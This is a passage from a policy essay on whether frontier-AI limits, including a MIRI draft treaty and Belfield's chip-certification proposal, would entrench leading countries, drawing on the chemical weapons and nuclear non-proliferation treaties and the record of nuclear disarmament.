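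### An equal rule and an unequal start

Suppose the MIRI draft took effect tomorrow for the leader and follower in the earlier catch-up example, whose largest training runs used 5×10^26 and 10^24 operations. The leader could keep selling its model, but the follower is already at the limit and couldn't train a larger one. The 500-fold gap in training computation would remain until the halt ended, and Scher and colleagues want the halt to last decades if necessary.

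The rule would apply equally to everyone and still preserve the leaders' position. A chemical weapons treaty on the same terms would have let Russia and the United States keep their old shells while forbidding everyone to fill new ones. Anyone would tolerate this arrangement for AI only because models, unlike shells, are useful. To justify a cap below the current frontier, Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 and the START nuclear treaty of 1991. Both made the leading powers scrap part of what they had, whereas the draft would let AI companies keep everything. The naval treaty is also an awkward precedent because it allowed Japan only three fifths of the battleship tonnage of Britain or the United States, and in 1934 Japan gave notice that it was leaving.

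The research ban would also burden followers more. A laboratory with few chips has the most to gain from a method that needs fewer. If researchers in Nairobi found a way to train a general model with a tenth of the computation, the draft would probably forbid them to publish it. Researchers in San Francisco would face the same prohibition, but their employer would already have a large model to sell.

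Open weights soften this a good deal. A health ministry could still download a model trained above the limit before the treaty. Adapting the mid-sized model in the earlier cost table would take about one five-hundredth of the computation at which approval is required. Late developers would therefore keep most everyday uses of AI, while the leaders would keep their closed models and the income from them.

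Negotiators could narrow the remaining gap by raising the cap for newcomers, by making the leaders retire their largest models, or by making them license those models to every party at cost. The draft requires none of these measures, and all of them have drawbacks. A higher cap would allow more training runs close to the dangerous level, retirement would take away services that people rely on, and licensing would cost the leaders money and leave them in control of the weights.

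### Banning something that nobody has

The superintelligence statement has one advantage over the chemical weapons treaty. Only some countries had chemical weapons in 1993, but no country has superintelligence, so a ban would leave no country with it.

The loss from a ban would also fall mainly on the leading countries. Suppose, for illustration, that American companies have a 70% chance of building superintelligence first, Chinese companies 25%, and everyone else together 5%. The United States and China would then bear 95% of the loss. The French novelist Anatole France mocked the law for forbidding rich and poor alike to sleep under bridges, a rule that in practice burdens only the poor. A ban on superintelligence would mainly burden the rich, since only they can afford to build it. It is hard to describe that as the leaders pulling up a ladder, since they are the closest to building the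 thing being banned.

In 1995 governments adopted a protocol against lasers designed to blind people, before any army had made them a standard weapon. Scher and colleagues cite the protocol but find it too weak to copy, because countries may still develop and test the lasers as long as they don't use or transfer them. They want to prevent anyone from making superintelligence, even by accident, so their proposal bans the steps that lead towards it.

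The argument from equality is weaker because the leading countries have already taken many of the steps towards superintelligence, even though nobody has it yet. A ban on superintelligence alone would treat every country alike, but it might come too late, since developers may not recognise superintelligence until they have built it. A ban that starts early enough to be safe has to cover work that the leading countries have already done and others have not. The further below today's frontier the treaty sets the limit, the more it preserves the leaders' advantage, unless they also give up what they already have above that limit.

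Progress since 2025 has made the choice harder. Scher and colleagues wrote that if an AI could substantially automate AI research, governments would have to control how people ran it as well as how they trained new models. They did not think the models of August 2025 had clearly reached that point. By the autumn of 2026, METR had found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. Under the draft's reasoning, governments may now need to control how people use the leaders' newest models. Such controls would reduce the leaders' advantage but might also cut off late developers that rent those models.

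### Civilian value

Critics can object that the comparison fails altogether because frontier AI, unlike chemical weapons, is good for a great deal. This objection does not quite fit the chemical convention, because many of the chemicals it covers are extremely useful and the purpose test lets companies go on making them. The treaty threatened almost none of the American chemical industry's products, and the industry supported it.

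The objection is stronger because the test would not work for superintelligence. Chlorine used to treat water does not become a weapon on its own. But according to MIRI's researchers, a superintelligence built to cure cancer would be as dangerous as one built for war, because its makers could not control its goals. If they are right, no good purpose makes the system safe, and no one can get its civilian benefits until that problem is solved. If they are wrong, a ban would cause the kind of delay that hurts poor countries most. So the same ban could be worthwhile for a rich country but not for a poor one, depending on a technical question that experts dispute.

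Scher and colleagues would allow and encourage research on specific applications such as diagnosis, drug discovery and climate modelling. The technical body that runs the treaty could also permit training runs above the main limit for medicine or self-driving vehicles. But the United States and China could each veto a permit, so a Nigerian institute that wanted to train a very large medical model would need both governments not to object. Under the chemical convention, by contrast, a company that makes large amounts of phosgene, a First World War poison gas now used to make plastics, has to declare its production and accept inspection, but it needs no foreign government's permission to start.

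An AI treaty could instead copy Schedule 1 and give every party the same allowance of large training runs for medicine and science. That would treat Nigeria and the United States alike, but with nearly 200 separate allowances, a run could go wrong in many more places. To reduce that danger, countries could pool their allowances in a few shared laboratories. They would then have to agree on where to put the laboratories, and that choice could be hard to change later, since the smallpox virus has been kept in the same two countries for four decades.

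## The reply that most states joined the unequal nuclear treaty

An equal rule can still keep the leaders ahead, so some defenders of limits stop arguing for equality and point to a precedent for unequal rules. Nearly every country has joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which lets five members keep nuclear weapons and forbids the rest to have them. If about 185 governments accepted those terms for the sake of a safer world, the argument goes, developing countries could accept an unequal limit on frontier AI.

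### The bargain, article by article

The treaty is a clear case of grandfathering. Article IX reserves the status of nuclear-weapon state for countries that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which are the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. Any other country can join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT) at a Glance*. That includes India, which has had nuclear weapons for decades.

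Under Article I, the five promise not to give nuclear weapons to anyone or help a non-nuclear state make them. Under Article II, all other members promise not to make or acquire them.

Article III requires only the non-nuclear members to accept inspections. Each must reach an agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that lets inspectors check that no nuclear material goes from peaceful uses into weapons. UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* says that a country that joins now must start negotiating at once and that the agreement must take effect within 18 months. Enforcement is patchy, and in April 2026 Equatorial Guinea, Guinea and Somalia still had no such agreement, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026). Article III also bars members from exporting nuclear material, or equipment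 for processing it, to a non-nuclear state unless inspections cover the material.

In return, Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" of all members to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes "without discrimination", as long as they comply with Articles I and II. Members that can share equipment, materials and knowledge must help the others, with particular regard for developing countries. The article does not specify amounts or technologies, so states have argued for decades over enrichment. The centrifuges that enrich uranium for a power station can also enrich it for a bomb. Iran has long argued that Article IV protects its enrichment plants. An American statement to a treaty conference, New Paradigms Forum's *NPT Article IV*, criticises "spurious claims" by states that others are wrongly blocking their nuclear programmes, and argues that the right depends on complying with the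 rest of the treaty.

Article V promised non-nuclear members the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions, such as for digging canals, at a price that excluded research costs, but nobody ever used it. In Article VI every party, including the five nuclear-weapon states, promises to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament. Under Article VIII any amendment needs the approval of all five, so each can veto a change to its own privileges. Article X lets a member leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk.

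### Who joined, and when

The UN General Assembly endorsed the draft in June 1968 by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions, according to the Arms Control Association's *Timeline of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT)*. Albania, Cuba, Tanzania and Zambia voted against it, but all four later joined the treaty. It took effect in March 1970 with 46 parties, when the UN had 126 members. The treaty had 91 parties by 1975 and now has 191, if one counts North Korea.

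Some of the late joiners had been among the treaty's sharpest critics. China refused to sign for more than two decades because it considered the treaty discriminatory, although it was one of the five countries the treaty favoured. It joined in March 1992, and France followed that August. In the early 1970s the Brazilian diplomat João Augusto de Araújo Castro accused the treaty of freezing the existing distribution of world power, which is essentially the ladder-pulling charge. Argentina joined in 1995 and Brazil in 1998. By the time Brazil joined, the two countries had ended their nuclear rivalry and set up a joint agency to inspect each other's sites.

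South Africa joined in July 1991. Two years later its government admitted that it had secretly built six nuclear devices and dismantled them before joining, a step that observers linked to the approaching end of apartheid. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, which had Soviet warheads on their soil when the Soviet Union broke up, all joined as non-nuclear states by the end of 1994.

India, Pakistan and Israel have never joined the treaty, and neither has South Sudan, which became independent in 2011. India objected on both principle and security grounds. In 1998 Jaswant Singh, then an adviser to India's prime minister, called the system "nuclear apartheid".

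North Korea joined the treaty in 1985, gave notice in March 1993 that it would leave, and suspended the notice a day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it announced that it would leave after the one remaining day of notice. It tested a bomb in 2006. Lawyers still dispute whether it left properly, which is why some counts of the membership come to 190. Iran may be the next to leave. Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) reports that its members of parliament debated leaving in November 2026, nine months after the United States and Israel attacked the country. Ebrahim Azizi, who chairs the parliament's national security committee, said that parliament would quickly pass an exit law once Iran's leaders decided to go, according to Parlamentskaya Gazeta's *Fars* (2026).

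The treaty originally ran for 25 years. In 1995 its members had to choose between extending it for fixed periods and extending it indefinitely, and many developing countries feared that an indefinite extension would let the five nuclear states keep their arsenals forever. The United States campaigned heavily for an indefinite extension. Its diplomats lobbied officials in every member state and arranged flights and hotels for Pacific island leaders to come to New York and vote. Indonesia and South Africa proposed tying the extension to stronger reviews and a list of disarmament principles, and a resolution on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction helped win over Arab governments. After agreeing to that package, the members extended the treaty indefinitely without a vote, which meant they could no longer threaten to let it lapse each time it came up for renewal.

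### Why they joined

Herzog (2025), in *Why States Join Multilateral Nuclear Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Treaties*, sorts the explanations into five groups: national security, international pressure, global norms, benefits that depend on the treaty, and domestic politics. No explanation has prevailed over the others.

Most members probably joined because they never wanted the bomb. Scott Sagan, a political scientist, describes the common view that states seek nuclear weapons only when they face a serious military threat they cannot meet in another way, and otherwise willingly go without. Senegal and Bolivia faced no such threat, and would have struggled to pay for a weapons programme anyway.

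Verdier (2008), in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*, shows how this explanation fits together with the others. Verdier treats the treaty as a contract that the nuclear powers offer to everyone else. If we leave out the temptation to join and then cheat, a country joins when

a + d ≥ z − c

Here z is what a country would gain from having nuclear weapons if its rival had none, and c is the cost of building them, so z − c is what the country gives up by joining the treaty. The reward for joining is a, and the punishment for staying out is d. Under the treaty, a and d are the same for every country, but a superpower can increase either for a particular country. The numbers in this table are invented.

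| Country | Gives up (z − c) | Treaty's own reward and punishment | Added by a superpower | Joins? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has no serious rival | 1 | 2 | Nothing | Yes |
| Has a rival and a protector | 5 | 2 | 3 in protection | Yes |
| Has a rival and is under threat | 5 | 2 | 3 in sanctions | Yes |
| Has a bitter rival | 17 | 2 | 3 in sanctions | No |

Verdier places Mexico, Peru, Morocco and other early members in the easy category. Norway had NATO's protection and did not need a bomb, whereas Sweden, outside NATO, kept a weapons programme until 1972. South Korea gave up its plan to buy a French plant that could have separated plutonium for bombs after the United States threatened to stop supplying fuel and equipment for a reactor and promised to keep its troops in the country. Taiwan's case was similar. Verdier found the statistical relation that the model predicts in the membership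 records, between what a country would give up by complying, the superpowers' offers and threats, and its decision to join.

Verdier's model doesn't capture how closely governments watch their rivals. It assumes that a country loses as much by being the only one without the bomb as it would gain by being the only one with it, so the condition for joining is the same whatever the rival does. Sweden's prime minister, Tage Erlander, told the Americans in 1963 that his country could build a bomb fairly quickly, but that its decision would depend on whether West Germany got one. A treaty that restrained both countries suited Sweden, whatever it let the Americans keep. Kaplow (2014) found that a state's compliance after joining also depends partly on how well the treaty has worked with other members. If AI follows the same pattern, Pakistan's decision on a frontier limit may depend more on what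 India does than on what the United States keeps.

The view that alliances helped persuade states to forgo nuclear weapons has fairly good statistical support. Philipp Bleek and Eric Lorber found in 2014 that countries with a security guarantee from a nuclear power were less likely to seek nuclear weapons. No such guarantee exists for AI, though a country that leads in AI could offer an ally help against cyberattacks or guaranteed access to its models.

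Civilian aid seems a weaker reason for joining, at least when the aid is for generating electricity, because only about two dozen of the treaty's members without nuclear weapons run nuclear power stations. Many more have had IAEA help with radiotherapy or pest control, but Pakistan gets such help too without having joined.

The aid also carried a risk, because this reward for giving up nuclear weapons sometimes went to countries that were trying to build them. In *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014), Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow used data on the IAEA's technical cooperation projects to show that countries receiving help with the nuclear fuel cycle, such as mining and processing uranium, were more likely to seek nuclear weapons. The finding does not prove that the aid led countries to seek weapons, since a government that already wants a bomb has reason to ask for this kind of help.

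### Two superpowers on the same side

Although South Korea and Taiwan gave in to one superpower, Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015) that the system as a whole needed two. Scholars had described the NPT either as a grand bargain that its members accepted freely or as a cartel of nuclear powers. In Coe and Vaynman's game-theoretic model, it has to be both. Forcing a country to stay non-nuclear takes so many resources that the superpowers can do it only if most countries comply voluntarily. But a few countries will want the bomb whatever the others do, so the superpowers have to stop them.

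Neither superpower would hold back its allies alone, because the other could gain an advantage by arming its own. Coe and Vaynman argue that both changed their minds after France and China got the bomb and became much harder to manage as allies. They document how the two governments worked together to negotiate and enforce the treaty. The data they assembled on how the superpowers reacted when a state refused to join or broke the rules also fit the model.

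The historian Leopoldo Nuti doubts Coe and Vaynman's account of why the superpowers cooperated. In *Article Review Forum 68*, introduced by Maddux (2017), he argues that the Soviet Union worried mainly about West Germany, and that the superpowers reached agreement because each could now destroy the other. If Coe and Vaynman are right, Washington and Beijing would cooperate on AI once their partners' own AI made those partners harder to control. On Nuti's account, they would cooperate once each felt exposed to the other's systems, which seems closer to the present situation. In the same forum, Julia Macdonald asks whether China would ever share the American interest in enforcement as the Soviet Union did. The Quincy Institute, an American think tank, argued in January 2026 that the nuclear powers still have good reason to cooperate, but that a three-way arms race is pushing other countries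 towards nuclear weapons.

### Whether the treaty changed anything

Defenders who cite the NPT usually mean both that countries joined it and that it worked. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* points out that no country has built a nuclear weapon while under the treaty and its inspections. Hanson (2026), in *The 2026 Review Conference on the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation*, calls the treaty remarkably successful overall.

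But this kind of success is hard to credit to the treaty. Suppose ten countries out of a hundred want nuclear weapons. Those ten stay out and build them, and the other ninety join. No member ever builds a bomb, even if the treaty has no effect.

Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to avoid this problem in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). They estimated how willing each government was to accept such commitments in general, then compared members of the NPT with non-members that seemed about equally willing. Members were still less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann and Lupu suggest that inspections let governments see what their neighbours are doing and give them more to lose by cheating, and that domestic politics also encourages compliance. Coe and Vaynman used a different method and also concluded that the regime has reduced proliferation substantially.

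Others are less sure. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* reviews 13 quantitative studies with mixed results and asks whether statistics can ever determine the treaty's effect. Very few countries have sought the bomb, and hardly any remain outside the treaty to serve as a comparison. The treaty probably did some good, but its effect is hard to separate from that of American alliances and threats.

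### What membership proves

Developing countries have signed an unequal treaty, the NPT, though critics of AI limits sometimes claim they never would. Of those that joined, all but North Korea have so far stayed. Staying is better evidence that they accept its terms than joining was, since a member can leave on three months' notice.

Wide membership does not show that the members thought the treaty fair. In Verdier's inequality, a country joins when the reward and the punishment together are large enough, and nobody can tell from its signature how much each contributed. The country with a protector and the country under threat in the table both count equally among the 191 members. Staying in is just as ambiguous, because a government that leaves can expect sanctions, suspicion or worse. Brazil had not obviously changed its view of the treaty's fairness when it joined in 1998, but its relationship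 with Argentina had changed, and so had the disadvantages of remaining almost alone outside the treaty. In 2017, 122 governments, nearly all of them NPT members, voted to adopt a separate treaty that bans nuclear weapons for everyone.

The record on the authority claim is mixed. The United States and the Soviet Union wrote the draft and presented identical texts in August 1967. Other governments then secured changes, and Mexico in particular pressed for a firmer promise on peaceful uses. These governments had more influence than late developers would have over a limit that Washington and Beijing settled between themselves, but they could not change the line that Article IX draws between nuclear-weapon states and all others.

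A defender of limits can therefore use the NPT to argue that an unequal AI treaty is feasible, but not that it would be just.

### Belfield's "NPT for AI"

Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher, worked out what an AI version might look like. His proposal borrows the export rule in Article III and leaves out the division between haves and have-nots in Article IX. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, calls it the Secure Chips Agreement, and it would work as follows:

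1. A country regulates frontier training at home. Its companies have to warn the government before a very large training run, protect the model's weights from theft, report large data centres and share the results of safety tests.
2. An International AI Agency, modelled on the IAEA, sets common standards and checks whether the country meets them.
3. Members of the agreement sell large quantities of the most advanced chips only to countries that pass. A country that fails can improve its rules and ask again.

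A country could not escape the threat by stockpiling chips, because they soon go out of date, and it would have hardly anyone else to buy from. Each type of equipment that nuclear suppliers control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas many steps in making an advanced chip depend on a single company. Those companies are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, so these five could run the agreement by themselves. The five would begin by giving every advanced chip an identity number and recording its owner. They would then introduce audits, then security features built into the chips, and finally refuse to sell to countries outside the system. Belfield and colleagues estimated that the rule would affect fewer than one chip in 400,000.

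In principle, Belfield's rule is fairer than the NPT. India can never become a nuclear-weapon state under Article IX of the treaty, but under the rule it could set up a competent regulator, pass inspection and train models as large as America's. The chip-making countries would have to meet the same standard.

Much depends on who decides which countries are certified. Belfield expects the agency would probably consist of American allies, without China, and admits that critics may see the agreement as an unfair and arrogant divide, as they see the NPT. He names the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia as buyers that might resent it. In the same paper, he also proposes that the United States and its allies train frontier models in a joint project. If governments adopted both ideas, a certified country could buy chips but still be outside the project that produced the largest models, so the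 old division would return.

Nuclear suppliers have also bent their rules for a country they wanted to please. Seven of them formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group after India's 1974 nuclear test, partly to prevent more tests like it. In September 2008 the group agreed to let its members trade with India, which had still not joined the NPT. India could then keep its nuclear weapons and still get the trade that other countries had given up the bomb to qualify for. A late developer might expect chip certification to work the same way, with strict rules for Kenya and flexible ones for an oil state with money to invest in American data centres.

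Belfield replies that American export controls already affect the whole market, and that certification would at least give countries a way to get restrictions lifted. This is a good answer for China but a weaker one for most late developers. Washington dropped its planned cap on their chip purchases, so they may be able to buy the chips without certification.

### A bomb and a model

Under the NPT, countries could give up nuclear weapons and keep civilian nuclear technology, because a power station is a separate object from a bomb and cannot explode like one. A frontier model may be both the weapon and the civilian technology. The same weights that help a chemist design a drug could help someone else design a poison, so a treaty that banned the model to prevent the second use would also prevent the first.

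Civilian and military nuclear technology overlap more than this contrast suggests. Enriching natural uranium to the 5% or so that most reactors use takes around 70% of the work needed to reach the 90% used in bombs. Under the NPT, states accept this overlap and let inspectors count the material. Ambiguity about a programme's purpose can even help enforcement. Pauly (2021), in *Deniability in the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, argues that governments caught seeking a bomb give in more readily when they can claim the programme was peaceful all along, because they can stop without losing face at home. A government caught doing a forbidden training run could likewise call it medical research and shut it down, though it could also use that excuse to continue.

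Belfield's agreement separates the two uses by the number of chips. The few dozen chips that run a diagnostic service for rural clinics would fall well below any sensible limit. But a large country that wanted to run AI across its whole economy would need many advanced chips, which it could also use for a frontier training run. The reward for compliance would then be the main ingredient of the training that the agreement controls, as with the nuclear aid that Brown and Kaplow studied. Frequent inspection might manage that risk, at least while frontier training still needs so many chips in one place.

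The larger difference is commercial. The NPT gave five countries a military advantage and considerable prestige, but it did not give them an industry. Germany and Japan gave up the bomb and still became two of the richest countries in the world, richer than several of the countries that kept it. The leading AI developers, by contrast, sell what a frontier limit would stop others from making. A country that renounced frontier training could share in the benefits as a customer, but it might find it much harder to become rich than Germany and Japan did.

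For the same reason, an AI treaty would probably require persuading more countries. Most NPT members gave up weapons they did not want, so z − c was small and the superpowers had to threaten or protect only a few countries. Nearly every government wants advanced AI, even if few can afford to train it. If z − c is large for dozens of countries, the treaty has to offer a much bigger reward, or the United States and China have to agree to coerce far more states than the Cold War superpowers did.

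## Whether leading states keep promises made to latecomers: the disarmament record

A bigger reward will persuade late developers only if they expect the leaders to deliver it. The NPT is a long-running test of such a promise. Other states agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons, and in return the five nuclear powers promised to negotiate towards disarmament, which would have ended the inequality that the treaty created.

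### One sentence without a deadline

The promise is a single sentence, Article VI of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It commits each party to negotiate "in good faith" on "effective measures" to stop the nuclear arms race "at an early date" and bring about nuclear disarmament. It also commits them to negotiate a treaty on general and complete disarmament, which would cover conventional forces too. The article gives no deadline more specific than "an early date", and it does not limit warheads or require inspections of the nuclear powers. The treaty appoints nobody to decide whether a country has broken the promise and sets no penalty for breaking it. Because Article VI applies to every member, the five nuclear powers can always answer that other countries have not done their share.

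The superpowers' August 1967 draft of the Non-Proliferation Treaty mentioned disarmament only in the preamble. Other governments asked for specific commitments, such as a ban on nuclear tests and an end to making bomb material. The superpowers refused, but added Article VI in January 1968 as a compromise.

The International Court of Justice (1996), the UN's main court, held in an advisory opinion for the General Assembly that Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires more than talks. Countries have "an obligation to achieve a precise result", which is nuclear disarmament in all its aspects. All 14 judges agreed that governments must bring the negotiations to a conclusion, although they split seven to seven on whether using nuclear weapons would generally be illegal. But advisory opinions are not binding, and this one left a practical problem. No country can conclude an agreement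 alone, and a court would struggle to decide which of nine nuclear-armed states was to blame for the lack of one.

### The Marshall Islands go to court

The United States exploded 67 nuclear weapons in the Marshall Islands between 1946 and 1958. In April 2014 the Marshall Islands tried to enforce the promise to disarm by bringing cases against all nine nuclear-armed states at the International Court of Justice. Conan reports in *Pacific News Minute* that the United States, Russia, China, France, Israel and North Korea ignored the suits because they do not accept the court's compulsory jurisdiction. Britain, India and Pakistan had accepted it, with conditions. India and Pakistan have never joined the NPT, so the Marshall Islands argued in the cases against them that the duty to disarm had become customary law, which binds every country.

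In October 2016 the court dismissed all three cases without considering whether anyone had broken the promise. The judges split eight to eight in the British case and the president's casting vote decided it, according to the International Court of Justice's *Obligations concerning Negotiations relating to Cessation of the Nuclear Arms Race* (2016). The votes in the Indian and Pakistani cases were nine to seven, according to the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation. In the British case, the majority found that no legal dispute existed when the Marshall Islands sued, because Britain could not have known it was being accused of a breach. The Marshall Islands had said at a conference in Mexico that states with nuclear arsenals were failing to meet their legal obligations, but Britain had not attended, and the statement did not mention Britain's own conduct.

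A country could have avoided that mistake by sending Britain a formal complaint first. But four months later, Britain stopped accepting the court's jurisdiction over cases about nuclear disarmament unless the other four recognised nuclear powers also consent.

The Marshall Islands had also sued in the United States, asking a federal court to order the government to call disarmament negotiations within a year. The Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of the case in *Republic of the Marshall Islands v. United States* (2017). The judges found that Article VI leaves the time, place and nature of the negotiations open and never defines "effective", so a court has no standard to apply. They also cited the Senate's 1969 debate on the treaty, in which Senator William Fulbright, urging his colleagues to approve it, said that it "does not impose any real restrictions on the nuclear powers". The judges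 called his view legally incorrect but still found that no American court could enforce the article.

### Which promises the leaders kept

The world had about 38,000 nuclear warheads when the NPT took effect in 1970 and about 70,000 at the peak in 1986. *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of the SIPRI yearbook (Kristensen and Korda 2026), estimates that there were 12,187 in January 2026, down more than four fifths from the peak and about two thirds from 1970.

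The total number of nuclear warheads is still falling, but only because the United States and Russia are dismantling warheads they had already retired. Military stockpiles, which hold the usable warheads, grew by about 130 in 2025 to 9,745. China's rose from around 600 to 620. Kristensen and Korda think countries may soon be adding warheads faster than they dismantle old ones.

The nuclear powers have also made more specific promises since 1968, some to each other and some to the NPT's members as a whole.

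| Promise | Made to | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destroy all medium-range ground-launched missiles (INF Treaty, 1987) | The other superpower | 1991 | Met, with 2,692 missiles destroyed; the United States left in 2019, accusing Russia of cheating |
| Finish negotiating a ban on nuclear tests (NPT conference, 1995) | All NPT members | 1996 | Met, but the ban is still not in force |
| Negotiate a ban on making bomb material (NPT conference, 2000) | All NPT members | 2005 | Talks have not begun |
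| Hold a conference on a Middle East without weapons of mass destruction (NPT conference, 2010) | All NPT members | 2012 | Organisers called it off |
| Deploy at most 1,550 long-range warheads each (New START, 2010) | The other superpower | 2018 | Met; the treaty expired in 2026 |

Washington and Moscow met the deadlines they set each other but mostly failed to deliver what they promised everyone else. Every promise in the table had a deadline, so deadlines alone do not explain the difference. The two-country treaties also set exact numbers and provided for inspectors, and each side could build more missiles if the other cheated. NPT members without nuclear weapons could make no comparable threat.

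The 2000 conference produced the most ambitious list, 13 "practical steps" that included an "unequivocal undertaking" by the nuclear powers to eliminate their arsenals. One step was to preserve the treaty limiting missile defences, which the United States left in 2002. Another was to bring the test ban into force, which requires 44 named countries to ratify it. The United States and China never have, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The 2010 conference reaffirmed the undertaking and adopted a plan of 64 actions, few of which set the nuclear powers a deadline or a numerical target.

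The leading states are not to blame for every failure. Talks on banning the production of bomb material need consensus, and Pakistan has blocked them since 2009. It objects that a ban on new production would let India keep a stock that Pakistan says is larger than its own. Critics of AI safety limits make the same complaint about grandfathering. Pakistan's objection has also delayed a limit on the leading states.

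New START was the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals. In September 2025 Vladimir Putin proposed that both countries keep to its limits for a year after it expired. Donald Trump said this sounded "like a good idea", but by January his view was "if it expires, it expires", according to NTI, an American nonprofit that works on nuclear risk. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that Washington had still not responded to the offer when the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. No treaty now caps strategic nuclear weapons, for the first time since 1972, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*.

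### Three failed conferences

NPT members meet about every five years to review how the treaty is working. They adopt a final document only by consensus, so a nuclear power can veto any criticism of itself. They have not adopted one since 2010. In 2015 the United States blocked the text over a new proposal for the Middle East conference that should have taken place in 2012. In 2022 Russia objected to references to the Ukrainian nuclear power station that its troops were occupying.

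The NPT review conference of April and May 2026 failed mainly over Iran. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, report that the United States insisted on a sentence saying Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran rejected it, and objected that the text no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its inspected nuclear sites. The conference president, Do Hung Viet, did not put the draft to a decision. He then proposed that states at least agree on a better review procedure, but Russia, China and Iran blocked that, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026).

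The draft would have given the non-nuclear members little even if it had passed. Flatoff and Kimball report that the five nuclear powers, who disagreed on almost everything else, worked together to remove specific commitments to reduce their weapons. The final version asked them for "constructive dialogue" that might help future arms control talks. The next review conference is in 2031.

### A ban without the nuclear powers

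Frustrated with this process, non-nuclear states wrote their own treaty. Norway, Mexico and Austria held conferences in 2013 and 2014 on what nuclear explosions do to people, and many governments concluded that they did not need to wait for the nuclear powers' consent. Peace and Health Blog's *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice on nuclear weapons* (2026) traces part of the legal case to 1996, when the court found that no treaty banned nuclear weapons completely and that countries had a duty to negotiate disarmament. In 2016 the General Assembly voted to start talks on a ban, and governments adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons in July 2017. It took effect in January 2021.

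The ban treaty has the timetable that Article VI lacks. A nuclear-armed country may join if it accepts a binding plan to destroy its weapons, and in 2022 the members set a ten-year limit for destroying them. No nuclear-armed country has joined, and the United States, Britain and France said on the day the treaty was adopted that they did not intend ever to do so. By December 2026, 101 countries had signed or joined it, according to nuclear-news' *Exciting conclusion to the Nuclear Ban Treaty review* (2026), which reprints a statement by the campaign group ICAN. Late developers could likewise write a frontier AI treaty with equal terms for all countries and adopt it by a large majority, but it would bind the leading developers' governments only if they chose to join.

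### Broken bargain or loose duty

Many non-nuclear states regard this record as a broken bargain. They gave up the bomb, accepted inspections and in 1995 agreed to make the treaty permanent, while the nuclear powers kept their weapons and are now replacing them. Rauf (2026), in *The Bomb Wins Again*, notes that members have failed at three conferences in a row to agree on a single substantive sentence about nuclear disarmament. The nuclear powers' plans are stronger evidence than these failures. Kristensen and Korda report that the United States, whose new land-based missile is years late, will keep the existing one in service until at least 2050, which suggests that it does not expect to disarm before then.

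The nuclear powers reply that they promised in Article VI to negotiate, and did so. American and Soviet leaders agreed a series of treaties and destroyed tens of thousands of warheads. Non-nuclear governments had asked for firm commitments in 1968, did not get them, and signed anyway, so they can hardly claim that the article set a deadline. On this view, Article VI imposes a loose duty, which deep cuts have partly met.

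The reply is fairly strong as a reading of the text but weaker as an explanation of the cuts. Arsenals nearly doubled in the treaty's first 16 years, and they fell when the Cold War ended and both superpowers had more weapons than they wanted. The duty to negotiate is also hard to reconcile with events in 2026. The United States has proposed talks among all five nuclear powers, while Russia offered to keep New START's limits. At the review conference, China's representative said his country had no interest in the American proposal and called it an attempt by the country with the largest arsenal to shift its responsibilities onto others. Each government can say that it is acting in good faith and that another is the obstacle, and Article VI provides no way to settle the dispute.

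A late developer has little reason to rely on such a promise, whichever reading is right. Either the leading states broke theirs and nobody penalized them, or the promise allowed a leading state and its rivals to build 30,000 more warheads.

### Whether slow disarmament weakens non-proliferation

A leading state might keep a promise that nobody can enforce if breaking it would make latecomers less cooperative. In *Nuclear Disarmament and Nonproliferation*, the political scientist Jeffrey Knopf (2012) sets out the arguments for and against what he calls the linkage hypothesis, that the nuclear powers' record on disarmament affects the spread of nuclear weapons.

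The nuclear powers' failure to disarm could encourage proliferation directly, if a country builds a bomb because another keeps one. Indian officials have often cited China's arsenal as a reason for India's. The failure could also contribute indirectly, if governments that feel cheated refuse to help enforce the rules against others. Brazil, for example, has refused to accept the IAEA's stricter inspections until the nuclear powers make more progress on disarmament. Sceptics answer that regional rivalries drive proliferation whatever the nuclear powers do, or that disarmament could make it worse, because allies that had relied on American weapons might want their own.

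Knopf concludes that signs of commitment to disarmament would tend to strengthen support for non-proliferation. In his view, the best reason to expect this is the psychology of fairness, since research shows that people react strongly when someone breaks a bargain, sometimes against their own interests. But in a Belfer Center summary for policymakers, *Bolstering Nonproliferation through Disarmament Progress*, he expects the effect to be "modest".

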